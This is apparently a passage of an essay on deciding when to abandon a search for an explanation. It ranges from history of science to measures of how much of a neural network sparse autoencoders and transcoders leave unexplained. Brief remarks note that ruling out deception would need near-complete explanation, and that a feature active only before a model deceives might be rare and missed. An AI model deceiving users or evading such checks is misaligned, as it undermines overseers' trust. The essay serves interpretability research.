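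Researchers may not know whether their methods can work at all. The toolkit from the last section has a 50% chance of being unable to find any explanation. By the same rule, we should stop using it after the 11th failure, when there is still a 40% chance that an explanation exists. If we can get a second toolkit, with its own 50% chance of being unable to find one, a first attempt with it is worth about twice the effort it takes. It therefore makes sense to switch toolkits and keep looking, unless the new one takes a great deal of effort to set up.

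The value of an explanation is often the hardest input to estimate. Penzias and Wilson wanted to get rid of noise that turned out to be radiation from the early universe, so an estimate based on their aim would have been far too low. The physicists who hoped that the Pioneer spacecraft would reveal a new law of gravity overestimated the value of an explanation.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a researcher who wants to continue can adjust one after every failure and always conclude that the next attempt is worthwhile. Some interpretability teams guard against this by setting a limit before they start. But a limit can be too rigid, since a researcher may learn something in the tenth attempt that makes the eleventh much more likely to succeed.

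### Should a committed person need more evidence before quitting?

Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to resist the evidence a little. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, discuss people who pursue difficult goals for years, such as doctoral students and aspiring novelists. These people often quit because setbacks have made them less confident of success, even though they value the goal as much as before. Most difficult projects look unpromising at some point, so people who switched as soon as another option had a higher expected value would seldom achieve anything difficult without a good deal of luck.

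Morton and Paul's solution concerns a person's evidential threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she changes her mind. They argue that the evidence about a distant goal is usually inconclusive, so equally rational people can have different thresholds. A threshold must first be acceptable by purely epistemic standards, such as how accurate the resulting beliefs tend to be. If several thresholds pass this test, a person may use one that keeps her from despairing too early. For example, a student who is still choosing a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should not make her quit. She still takes the exam seriously, changing how she studies and keeping track of her results. If the bad results continue, at some point she sharply lowers her expectations.

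An obvious objection is that this licenses wishful thinking, since the student demands more evidence of failure because staying confident is useful to her, and a belief's usefulness does not make it true. Morton and Paul answer that usefulness never counts as evidence and only helps her choose among thresholds that are already acceptable without it. Any acceptable threshold requires her to give up her optimism when the evidence against it becomes compelling. They also deny that committing to a foolish aim can make it reasonable. An adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, and always failed, has compelling evidence that she will never be a world-class runner. Resolving to become one does not remove that evidence, which is strong enough to meet even her higher threshold.

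These replies answer the objection in principle, but in practice the researcher who wants to go on also decides whether the evidence has become compelling. The stopping rule provides a partial check, although Morton and Paul state their view mainly in terms of beliefs, not probabilities. Two researchers might reasonably start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and stop after 21 and 42 failures respectively. If the second refuses to stop, saying that her 42 attempts were poor tests with only a 1% chance of detection each, she can go on believing in the explanation, but she weakens the case for another attempt of the same kind. If finding the explanation is worth 100 times the effort of one attempt, such an attempt would be only just worth making even if she were certain that an explanation existed. To justify going on, she needs a reason to think that the next attempt will be better than the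 earlier ones.

A person who reasons by one standard before she commits herself and by another afterwards has to make sense of the change. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul, argues that they cannot explain how she does this because they neglect her freedom. When she asks whether she will succeed, she is not just predicting an event, since the outcome depends partly on what she decides to do. This seems a better point about finishing a doctorate than about finding an explanation, because a researcher's determination does not affect whether the explanation exists. For example, whether there was a planet inside Mercury's orbit did not depend on how determined astronomers were to find one.

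Morton and Paul also restrict their advice to people who can recover from failure. They repeat an anecdote from the psychologist Claude Steele about organic chemistry at Princeton, where a bad grade can keep a student out of medical school. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop the course and take it again later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students took the advice, but black students more often persisted and received low grades. Morton and Paul think it may be more rational for someone with little money or support to remain very sensitive to signs of failure. By the same reasoning, a laboratory on its last grant should need less evidence to drop a question than one with secure funding.

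### Why everyone should not stop at once

A researcher's stubbornness may also benefit her colleagues more than it benefits her. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide its researchers among competing lines of research. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* quotes his example of chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. In the quoted passage, if every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all soon change sides because of this tiny change in the evidence.

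A made-up example shows what the community loses in this way. Suppose that 40 groups can each make one attempt to answer a question, and that only one of two lines of research can lead to the answer. The right line is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and an attempt on the right line succeeds one time in ten. A single group has an 8% chance on A and a 2% chance on B, so if each group simply maximises its own chance of success, all 40 choose A. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

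0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) ≈ 0.79.

If 27 groups work on A and 13 on B, the chance is

0.8 × (1 − 0.9²⁷) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9¹³) ≈ 0.90.

No other division does better. A 40th group on A would add only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas the first group on B adds 2. The groups on B can agree with the others about the evidence, and even believe that B is probably the wrong line, and still be doing what is best for the community.

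Kitcher argues that scientists who care about fame may divide up better than those who care only about the truth, because they have a reason to avoid a crowded field. In this example, ambition helps only a little. Suppose each group wants to be first, and all successful groups are equally likely to be first. A group that moves to B alone has a 2% chance of winning, slightly better than its chance as one of 40 groups on A. But a second group would lower its chance by following, so the division would be 39 to 1, and the overall chance of success would rise only from 79% to 81%.

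Thirteen groups will probably work on B only if somebody pays them to. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science, not only on an invisible hand. It also helps if researchers differ. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several models, traces many of the benefits of dividing the work to such differences. If some researchers need much more evidence than others before they quit, a few will stay on an unpromising line of research without anyone planning it.

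The argument has limits. If the community has only a few groups, or if B has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, it may be best to put every group on A. If neither line is worth the resources it takes, every group should drop both.

### The circle-squarers

The Paris Academy of Sciences made such a decision when it stopped examining attempts to square the circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reconstructs the decision from the Academy's manuscripts. On 3 May 1775 the members discussed a paper by La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans. He claimed that π was exactly 256/81, or about 3.16, using a method that defined the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686, and its members asked whether they should keep spending so much time on them without result.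 They voted to stop, and also stopped examining attempts to trisect the angle and to build perpetual motion machines.

The Academy published four reasons. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had offered proofs that a more general version of the problem was impossible. More than 70 years of experience had convinced the members that their criticism did not persuade the authors. The Academy also hoped to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. Finally, it wanted to protect families, some of which had already been harmed by an obsession with the problem. Jacob considers the last reason exaggerated, since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably.

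As early as 1701, the Academy's published proceedings had remarked that if geometers were content with very strong likelihood instead of proof, they would long since have agreed that squaring the circle was impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had more recently proved that π is not a fraction, a step towards Lindemann's proof, but few people noticed. According to Jacob, the Academy probably acted in 1775 because Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, who had written nearly all the reports on these papers for more than ten years, took on the publication of an astronomical yearbook that year and had much less time. The other members were busier too, so the Academy had less time to read papers that were about as likely to be correct as before.

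The members disagreed about whether the papers were worth reading, not about whether one of them might contain a solution. Jeaurat hoped to teach the authors some mathematics, so he thought a report could be worthwhile even if the paper was wrong. Jean le Rond d'Alembert had once written six reports on ten papers in which the same monk repeated the same error. After that he wrote at most a few lines about any such paper, and he eventually led the members who wanted to stop.

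The Academy stopped reading submissions, but it did not forbid anyone to study π. In 1777 it examined a paper that claimed to prove that squaring the circle was impossible. Jacob suggests that the title may have given the members hope of a real proof, but the paper turned out to be worthless. Nobody could have been certain in 1775 that the Academy would not miss a correct solution. It missed none, because squaring the circle and trisecting an arbitrary angle with straightedge and compass are impossible, and so is perpetual motion.

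### Medicines without a known mechanism

Doctors can use a treatment that nobody can explain while researchers keep looking for the explanation. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston, and a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck. Within months, surgeons in Europe were using ether too. Nobody knew how it prevented pain, but waiting to find out would have meant continuing to operate on patients who were awake.

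Anaesthetists relied on signs they could observe rather than on a known mechanism. The London doctor John Snow described in 1847 the stages patients pass through as they take in more ether, and he designed an inhaler that controlled its concentration. Anaesthetists watched a patient's breathing, eyes and movements and adjusted the dose. They could correct many mistakes because the drugs act within minutes and wear off. In the 1960s researchers introduced a standard measure of a drug's strength, the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. They could measure this for a new drug without knowing how it worked.

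Meanwhile others kept trying to find out how anaesthetics work. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that anaesthetics are generally stronger the better they dissolve in olive oil. Many researchers therefore thought that the drugs acted on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit a firefly enzyme that contains no fat, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Researchers later identified proteins in nerve cells that the drugs act on, including the receptor for GABA, a substance that makes nerve cells less active. They still don't agree on how these effects make a person unconscious.

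Doctors' experience with many patients did not protect those who differed from the rest. In 1960 doctors in Melbourne reported on a young man who feared anaesthesia because ten of his relatives had died after it. The cause was an inherited condition in which inhaled anaesthetics can make the muscles release calcium uncontrollably and body temperature rise dangerously. Because doctors now know this, they can test members of affected families, choose other anaesthetics and treat an attack with a drug that reduces the calcium release.

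Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins. In the meantime, patients could feel whether their pain had eased and check with a thermometer whether their fever had fallen. Doctors knew the usual doses and had noticed that aspirin could make the stomach bleed. Vane's discovery helped explain both the relief and the bleeding, because prostaglandins contribute to pain and fever and also protect the stomach lining.

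It also helped doctors find a new use for the drug. Around 1950 the California doctor Lawrence Craven had reported that his patients who took aspirin did not have heart attacks, but he had no comparison group and few colleagues paid attention. In the 1970s researchers found that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough. In 1988 a trial of about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks found that a month of low-dose aspirin reduced deaths from heart attacks, strokes and related causes by about 23% over five weeks.

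Such trials were still necessary after the mechanism was known. Drug companies used a more detailed account of it to design painkillers that would not harm the stomach. One of these, rofecoxib, went on sale in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

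## How much of a large neural network is left over after it has been interpreted?

Whether it is worth trying again to explain a neural network depends partly on how much of it is still unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what networks do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers have no agreed unit for this gap and instead measure narrower things, such as how closely an explanation reproduces a network's activations or predictions. The same explanation can look nearly complete by one measure and poor by another.

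### Variance unexplained

The fraction of variance unexplained compares a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error with how much the activations vary:

fraction of variance unexplained = mean squared error ÷ variance of the activations.

The variance is the mean squared distance of the activations from their average. An autoencoder that always returned the average activation would leave 100% of the variance unexplained, and a perfect one would leave 0%. Many papers instead report the variance explained, which is 100% minus the unexplained percentage.

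Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and we record both on four inputs.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 4, 6, 4, 6 |
| Average | 10 | 5 |
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Error on each input | 2 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 0.64 |
| Variance unexplained | 4% | 64% |

The figure for the whole layer depends on how it is calculated. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) add up the errors and the variances before dividing, which here gives 4.64 ÷ 101, or about 5%. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) calculate a share for each number in the activation and average the shares when they predict whole activations, which here gives 34%. The pooled figure mostly describes neuron A, because A varies much more, while the averaged figure counts both neurons equally.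 Dividing by the squared activations without subtracting the average, as in the earlier example of French text about money, would give 2%. Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

We can't tell from any of these figures whether the missing part matters. The network might hardly use neuron B, or its answer might depend on it.

### Loss recovered

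To find out, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the network, and see how much worse its predictions become. They measure this by the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually comes next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Suppose a network normally has a loss of 2.0. When researchers replace one layer's activations with zeros, the loss rises to 10.0, and when they use the autoencoder's reconstruction, it is 2.4. Then

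loss recovered = (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) = 95%.

The result depends on what we compare the reconstruction with. If researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, the loss might rise only to 6.0, and the same reconstruction would recover 90%. Papers also don't always use "loss recovered" to mean the same thing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the rise in loss with the reconstruction divided by the rise with zeros. In this example that is 0.4 ÷ 8.0 = 5%, the share of the loss that the reconstruction fails to recover.

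A bigger problem, even if everyone uses the same formula, is that a language model without one of its layers may fail at basic grammar, so almost any reasonable reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose that a much smaller network, which can't write a working program or solve an algebra problem, has a normal loss of 2.4. A reconstruction that recovers 95% of the large network's loss then makes the large network no better at prediction than the small one. The missing 5% might include everything that only the large network can do.

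### How much is enough?

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). They pointed out that GPT-2 small, a weak language model from 2019, already closes most of the gap between a damaged network's performance and GPT-4's. Greenblatt measured performance from the baseline of a model that uses only the frequencies of words or pairs of words. He estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance on this scale would only reach the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He suggested a standard of about 99% for large models, though he called his figures rough.

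Explanations at the time were far from that standard. Nanda's best example was a single attention head in GPT-2 small. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, and this one mainly does "copy suppression", making the model less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared. When researchers restricted the head to copy suppression, it kept 77% of its effect on the loss in ordinary text. With a more specific account of how the head does this, the figure was only 30 to 40%. Induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The dialogue gives an even lower figure for these, 10 to 20%.

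Nanda replied that GPT-4 probably gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, and that researchers could study those cases directly. He also suspected that the test itself causes some of the drop in performance. Replacing an activation gives the rest of the network inputs unlike any it met in training, so it may do badly even if the explanation is good. (Other components can also make up for a damaged one, an effect called self-repair, which makes such tests harder to interpret.) His opponents saw no reason to blame the test rather than the explanation. One way to find out, also discussed in the dialogue, is to retrain the rest of the network around the explanation. If the loss then returned to normal, the test would have caused the drop.

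The dialogue also includes a proposal for a better scale, the computing power needed to train a network to the same loss. In the made-up example, if someone could train a network to a loss of 2.4 with a hundredth of the computing power, an explanation with "95% recovered" would be only as good as that network. This scale avoids the choice between zeros and averages, but it still combines many abilities into one number.

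How much of a network needs to be explained also depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to know why a chatbot refused a harmless request. But showing that no part of the network is planning to deceive its users means worrying about every unexplained part, and the dialogue mentions a standard of about 99.9% for this.

### Circuits for one task

Researchers can explain much more when they study a single task. In 2022 a team that included Shlegeris studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary", the indirect object, a higher probability than "John". The team found a circuit of attention heads that produces this result. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining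 name to the output. To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of the heads outside it with averages over similar sentences, and the model still gave the right name a clearly higher probability.

The test measures how strongly the model prefers one name to another in one type of sentence. It doesn't measure what the same attention heads do in other English text, where they may have other functions. So an interpretation can explain most of the model's behavior on the task and still leave much of what each head does unexplained.

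Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method that works on any prompt (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Language models of this type alternate between attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the team trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the blocks of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses only a few features at a time. But it predicts a block's output instead of reconstructing an existing activation, and each of its features can contribute to all later blocks. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

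They then ran the research model with the transcoder in place of every block of neurons. To leave out easy cases, they used prompts on which the original model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the most likely next word matched the original model's on 50% of these prompts. One reason for the mismatches is that errors pass from each layer to the next and can grow.

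To study one prompt in detail, the team corrected the transcoder's errors by adding back, at each layer, the exact difference between its output and the original block's. They also held each attention head's weighting of the words fixed at its values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the team put back what the transcoder missed. Their graphs of the computation show this missing part as "error nodes". Arrows lead from an error node to later features but none lead into it, so a reader can trace the error's effects but not its causes.

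Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out part of the computation, and no error node marks the omission. In one example, the team asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for their first letters, which lead to the answer, "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their method does not explain.

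Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of arrows, so the team removes the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%, but the remaining graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. The LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* reports that error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially when prompts are complex, rare or unlike the training data. If so, the graphs are least complete for the unusual cases that people would most like to understand.

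### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

A 2024 study found that the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the curve that best fits the results levels off above zero, which suggests that larger dictionaries alone would not eliminate the error. Engels and colleagues then tried to find out what the remaining error, which they call dark matter, consists of.

They used 329 autoencoders that others had trained on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of text and collected about 247,000 activations, each with its error. Then they tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula, which multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They fitted the formula to 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000.

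Suppose the dictionary has no feature for legal text, and the direction for legal text is at right angles to all the directions it does have. The error then contains exactly the part of the activation that lies along the missing direction, and a linear formula can extract it. So missing features tend to produce linearly predictable errors. The formula works less well when the autoencoder wrongly switches a feature on or leaves it off, because these errors appear and disappear abruptly.

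The formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, which the paper's abstract summarises as "about half". A similar formula predicted only the size of the error, not its direction. It usually accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance, though it did much worse in the first and last few layers. Engels and colleagues also considered whether the error was predictable only because the reconstructions are about 10% too small, since an error that was just a tenth of the activation would be easy to predict. But the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, and it mostly doesn't.

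They call the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant over dictionaries of very different sizes. This held when the number of features in use at one time stayed about the same. The following made-up figures show the pattern, as percentages of the variance in the original activations.

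| Dictionary | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Large | 4% | 10% | 14% |

If the trend continued, even an enormous dictionary would leave all of the nonlinear error and, according to the fitted curve, some of the linear error. In the other layers the team examined, the nonlinear error seemed to shrink somewhat as the dictionary grew, although they had few autoencoders to compare there. This error also shrank if the autoencoder could use more features at once, but explanations with more features are harder to read.

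Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same words as smaller ones. If a smaller dictionary has already failed on a passage, a larger one's failure is therefore little further evidence that the passage can't be explained, as with repeated attempts that use the same toolkit.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error has structure by training new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error, in a case where the two parts were about the same size. The new autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. The features learned from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but together with other tests they suggest that a larger dictionary could learn fewer features from the nonlinear error than from the linear error.

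The network still uses the nonlinear error. When the team added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear error were noise that the network ignores, adding it back would not have improved the predictions.

The team also tried to reduce the unexplained variance. A slower, more careful method of choosing features from the same dictionary cut the total by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier components of the network did better, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error, which shows that at least some of that error has structure.

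The linear error seems to arise partly because the dictionaries are too small, since larger ones reduce it. Some of its directions may still have no meaning people could name, because a dense jumble confined to a few directions would also be linearly predictable. The nonlinear error is better evidence for claim (c), that present methods will not find the explanation, if "present methods" means sparse autoencoders of this kind. It gives little support to claim (a), that there is no explanation, because it affects the network's predictions and researchers can already detect that some of it depends on earlier steps.

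### Networks that have learned nothing

All these measures assume that the explained part really is explained. One way to check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. If the method finds just as many meaningful features there, its success on a trained network doesn't show that it has found what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the finished models and several random versions. One of these was the model before training, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. As a control that should fail, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

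They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used another language model to describe each feature based on the texts that activated it most. To score a description, they gave the same model passages with some words marked, and it predicted from the description alone whether the marked words had activated the feature.

In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. The smallest models were an exception, with the random versions scoring lower than the trained ones. When random numbers replaced the words, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores.

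A random network can have meaningful features even though it has learned nothing, because it still receives real text and the same word produces similar activations each time. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to the word "river", which is easy to describe, in a network that has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas in trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

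The autoencoders did find something different in the trained networks, but the standard scores did not reveal it. The result weakens the argument that if people can describe a feature, the network must have learned it. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that features from trained networks are meaningless. They also cite an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

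By early 2026, Korznikov and colleagues had run a related test in which they randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the network. (Disappointing results on practical tasks had meanwhile led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.) They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random and let the autoencoder learn only when to use them. In another, they fixed at random what each feature responds to, but not the threshold at which it activates. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

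The third version did almost as well as normal autoencoders. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a normal autoencoder. In a test of how well a language model could describe its features, it scored 0.88 against 0.90. It also did about as well at making targeted changes to facts, such as getting the model to place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak in Paris.

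Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This seems right, but the third version is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting one, so the autoencoder can learn a good deal. The more strictly random versions did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only 58 and 60% of the variance, and they usually scored about 0.6 on changing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders. But on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, an autoencoder with completely random directions matched a normal one, at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features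 to choose from, one is likely to fit the concept by chance.

### Planted features and mechanisms

Testing a method on random networks shows how often it reports a discovery when the network has learned nothing. To estimate the chance that it detects something that is there, we need to test it on networks where we have planted a known structure, much as Lord Rayleigh added hydrogen to his nitrogen.

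Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 features with known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained four common types of sparse autoencoder on the activations and set each to use the correct total number of features and the correct number at once. In the simplest test, where all the features were equally common, one type, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

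In a more realistic test, some features were much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features because 3,200 directions are so crowded in a 100-dimensional space that many different sets of them give similar sums.

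The search failed here because of the methods used. The features existed, and a slightly different method found them, at least in the simplest test. If we had seen only the three failures, we might have concluded that the activations had no such features.

We can use these recovery rates as detection chances in the formula for failed attempts. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a network has a certain feature, and then we don't find it in the dictionary. With a detection chance of 8%, the probability falls only to

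0.5 × 0.92 ÷ (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5) ≈ 48%.

If we start out 50% confident that a model has a certain feature, and our method has a 43% chance of detecting it if it exists, then failing to find it lowers our confidence to 36%. For rare features the chance of detection is close to zero, so failing to find one is almost no evidence that it is absent. A feature that is active only when a model is about to deceive someone might well be rare.

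These rates may not hold for real networks, where features are often related to each other and may not be simple directions. They also depend on the ratio of features to dimensions. Heap and colleagues planted features in a similar way and recovered them almost perfectly when the penalty for using many features was neither too high nor too low. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier tests of this kind typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs used 32 times as many, which is closer to the dictionaries researchers use in practice.

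Researchers can also build a whole known mechanism into a model and check whether an interpretation method recovers it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used for circuit tracing on a small artificial model that computes logical functions step by step. Suppose the model works out A from the input, then B from A, and then the answer from B. The transcoder can learn to calculate A, B and the answer separately from the input. It then gives the right answer every time but shows three short paths where the model has one long one. The study finds that the usual penalties for complexity can encourage this, because they are lower when fewer features are active.

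Such a mistake can leave no reconstruction error, so neither unexplained variance nor recovered loss would reveal it. The study also reports preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models. Transcoders that write only to their own layer and transcoders that write to all later layers sometimes gave sharply different accounts of how a model produced the same behaviour. Nobody has planted the mechanism in a real model, so researchers have to intervene on the model to decide between the two accounts.

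## Can even a very small neural network be explained completely?

Researchers can check an explanation of a very small neural network on every possible input, which they cannot do for a large language model. Several groups have therefore tried to explain small networks completely.

### Adding on a clock

The favourite task of researchers who study very small networks is modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero when it reaches a certain number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. They often use a modulus of 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers.

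In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network of the type used for language models does clock arithmetic, in which the count starts again after a full turn. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

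The network then gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. For the numbers a and b and the possible answer c, the score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59),

where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle. The right answer scores 1. With a frequency of 1, its neighbours score 0.994, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. With frequencies of 12, 18, 21 and 22, for example, the right answer scores 4 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.9.

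A layer of neurons sits between the circles and the scores. Nanda and colleagues described its inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn the inputs into the outputs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), called this method the clock algorithm and found that similar networks can learn a different one from the same data. The pizza algorithm, as they named it, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock again. The scores get weaker as the average approaches the centre of the circle:

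score = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

If two numbers are on opposite sides, like 3 and 9 on the clock, their average is the centre, which has no direction. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one frequency's circle usually aren't on another's. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks learned more complicated ones.

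In the pizza algorithm, the layer of neurons has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every pair of numbers and confirmed that it does, but this did not show how it doubles the angle.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step. Suppose the average lies in the direction θ and a possible answer lies at the angle γ. Each neuron has a preferred direction φ. It is active if θ is within 90 degrees of φ, with an activation proportional to cos(θ − φ), and it adds to each answer's score in proportion to cos(γ − 2φ). In other words, it favours answers near twice its own direction. If there were infinitely many neurons, with directions spread evenly around the circle, their contributions would add up to

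∫ ReLU[cos(θ − φ)] cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ),

where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is largest when γ equals 2θ, so the layer has doubled the angle. The real layer has only 512 neurons, divided among a few frequencies. It approximates the integral in the way students learn to estimate the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles, with one rectangle for each neuron.

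When Yip and colleagues tried every input, the approximation was off by 3 to 5%. They also used their explanation to prove an upper limit of 48 to 70% on the error without trying every input. This limit was far above the measured error because the team did not know how to account efficiently for the rectangles' uneven spacing and the way their errors partly cancel. Their explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks they trained in the same way, only 100 had the same main frequency going into and coming out of every neuron.

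They also found a mechanism that the earlier accounts had missed. In the network they studied most closely, the pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for 98%, even though the network averages the points. The clock formula fit better because each neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency. This second response raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weak. The 14% that the pizza formula left unexplained therefore reflected a mechanism that made the network more reliable.

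### Later accounts of modular addition

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock, the pizza and the methods of deeper networks as versions of one abstract procedure rather than as separate algorithms. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every group. If so, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, which is roughly what they found in trained networks.

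In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the original clock networks and examined the inputs to its neurons at one frequency. More than 99% of the variance lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the same disc as in a pizza network. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

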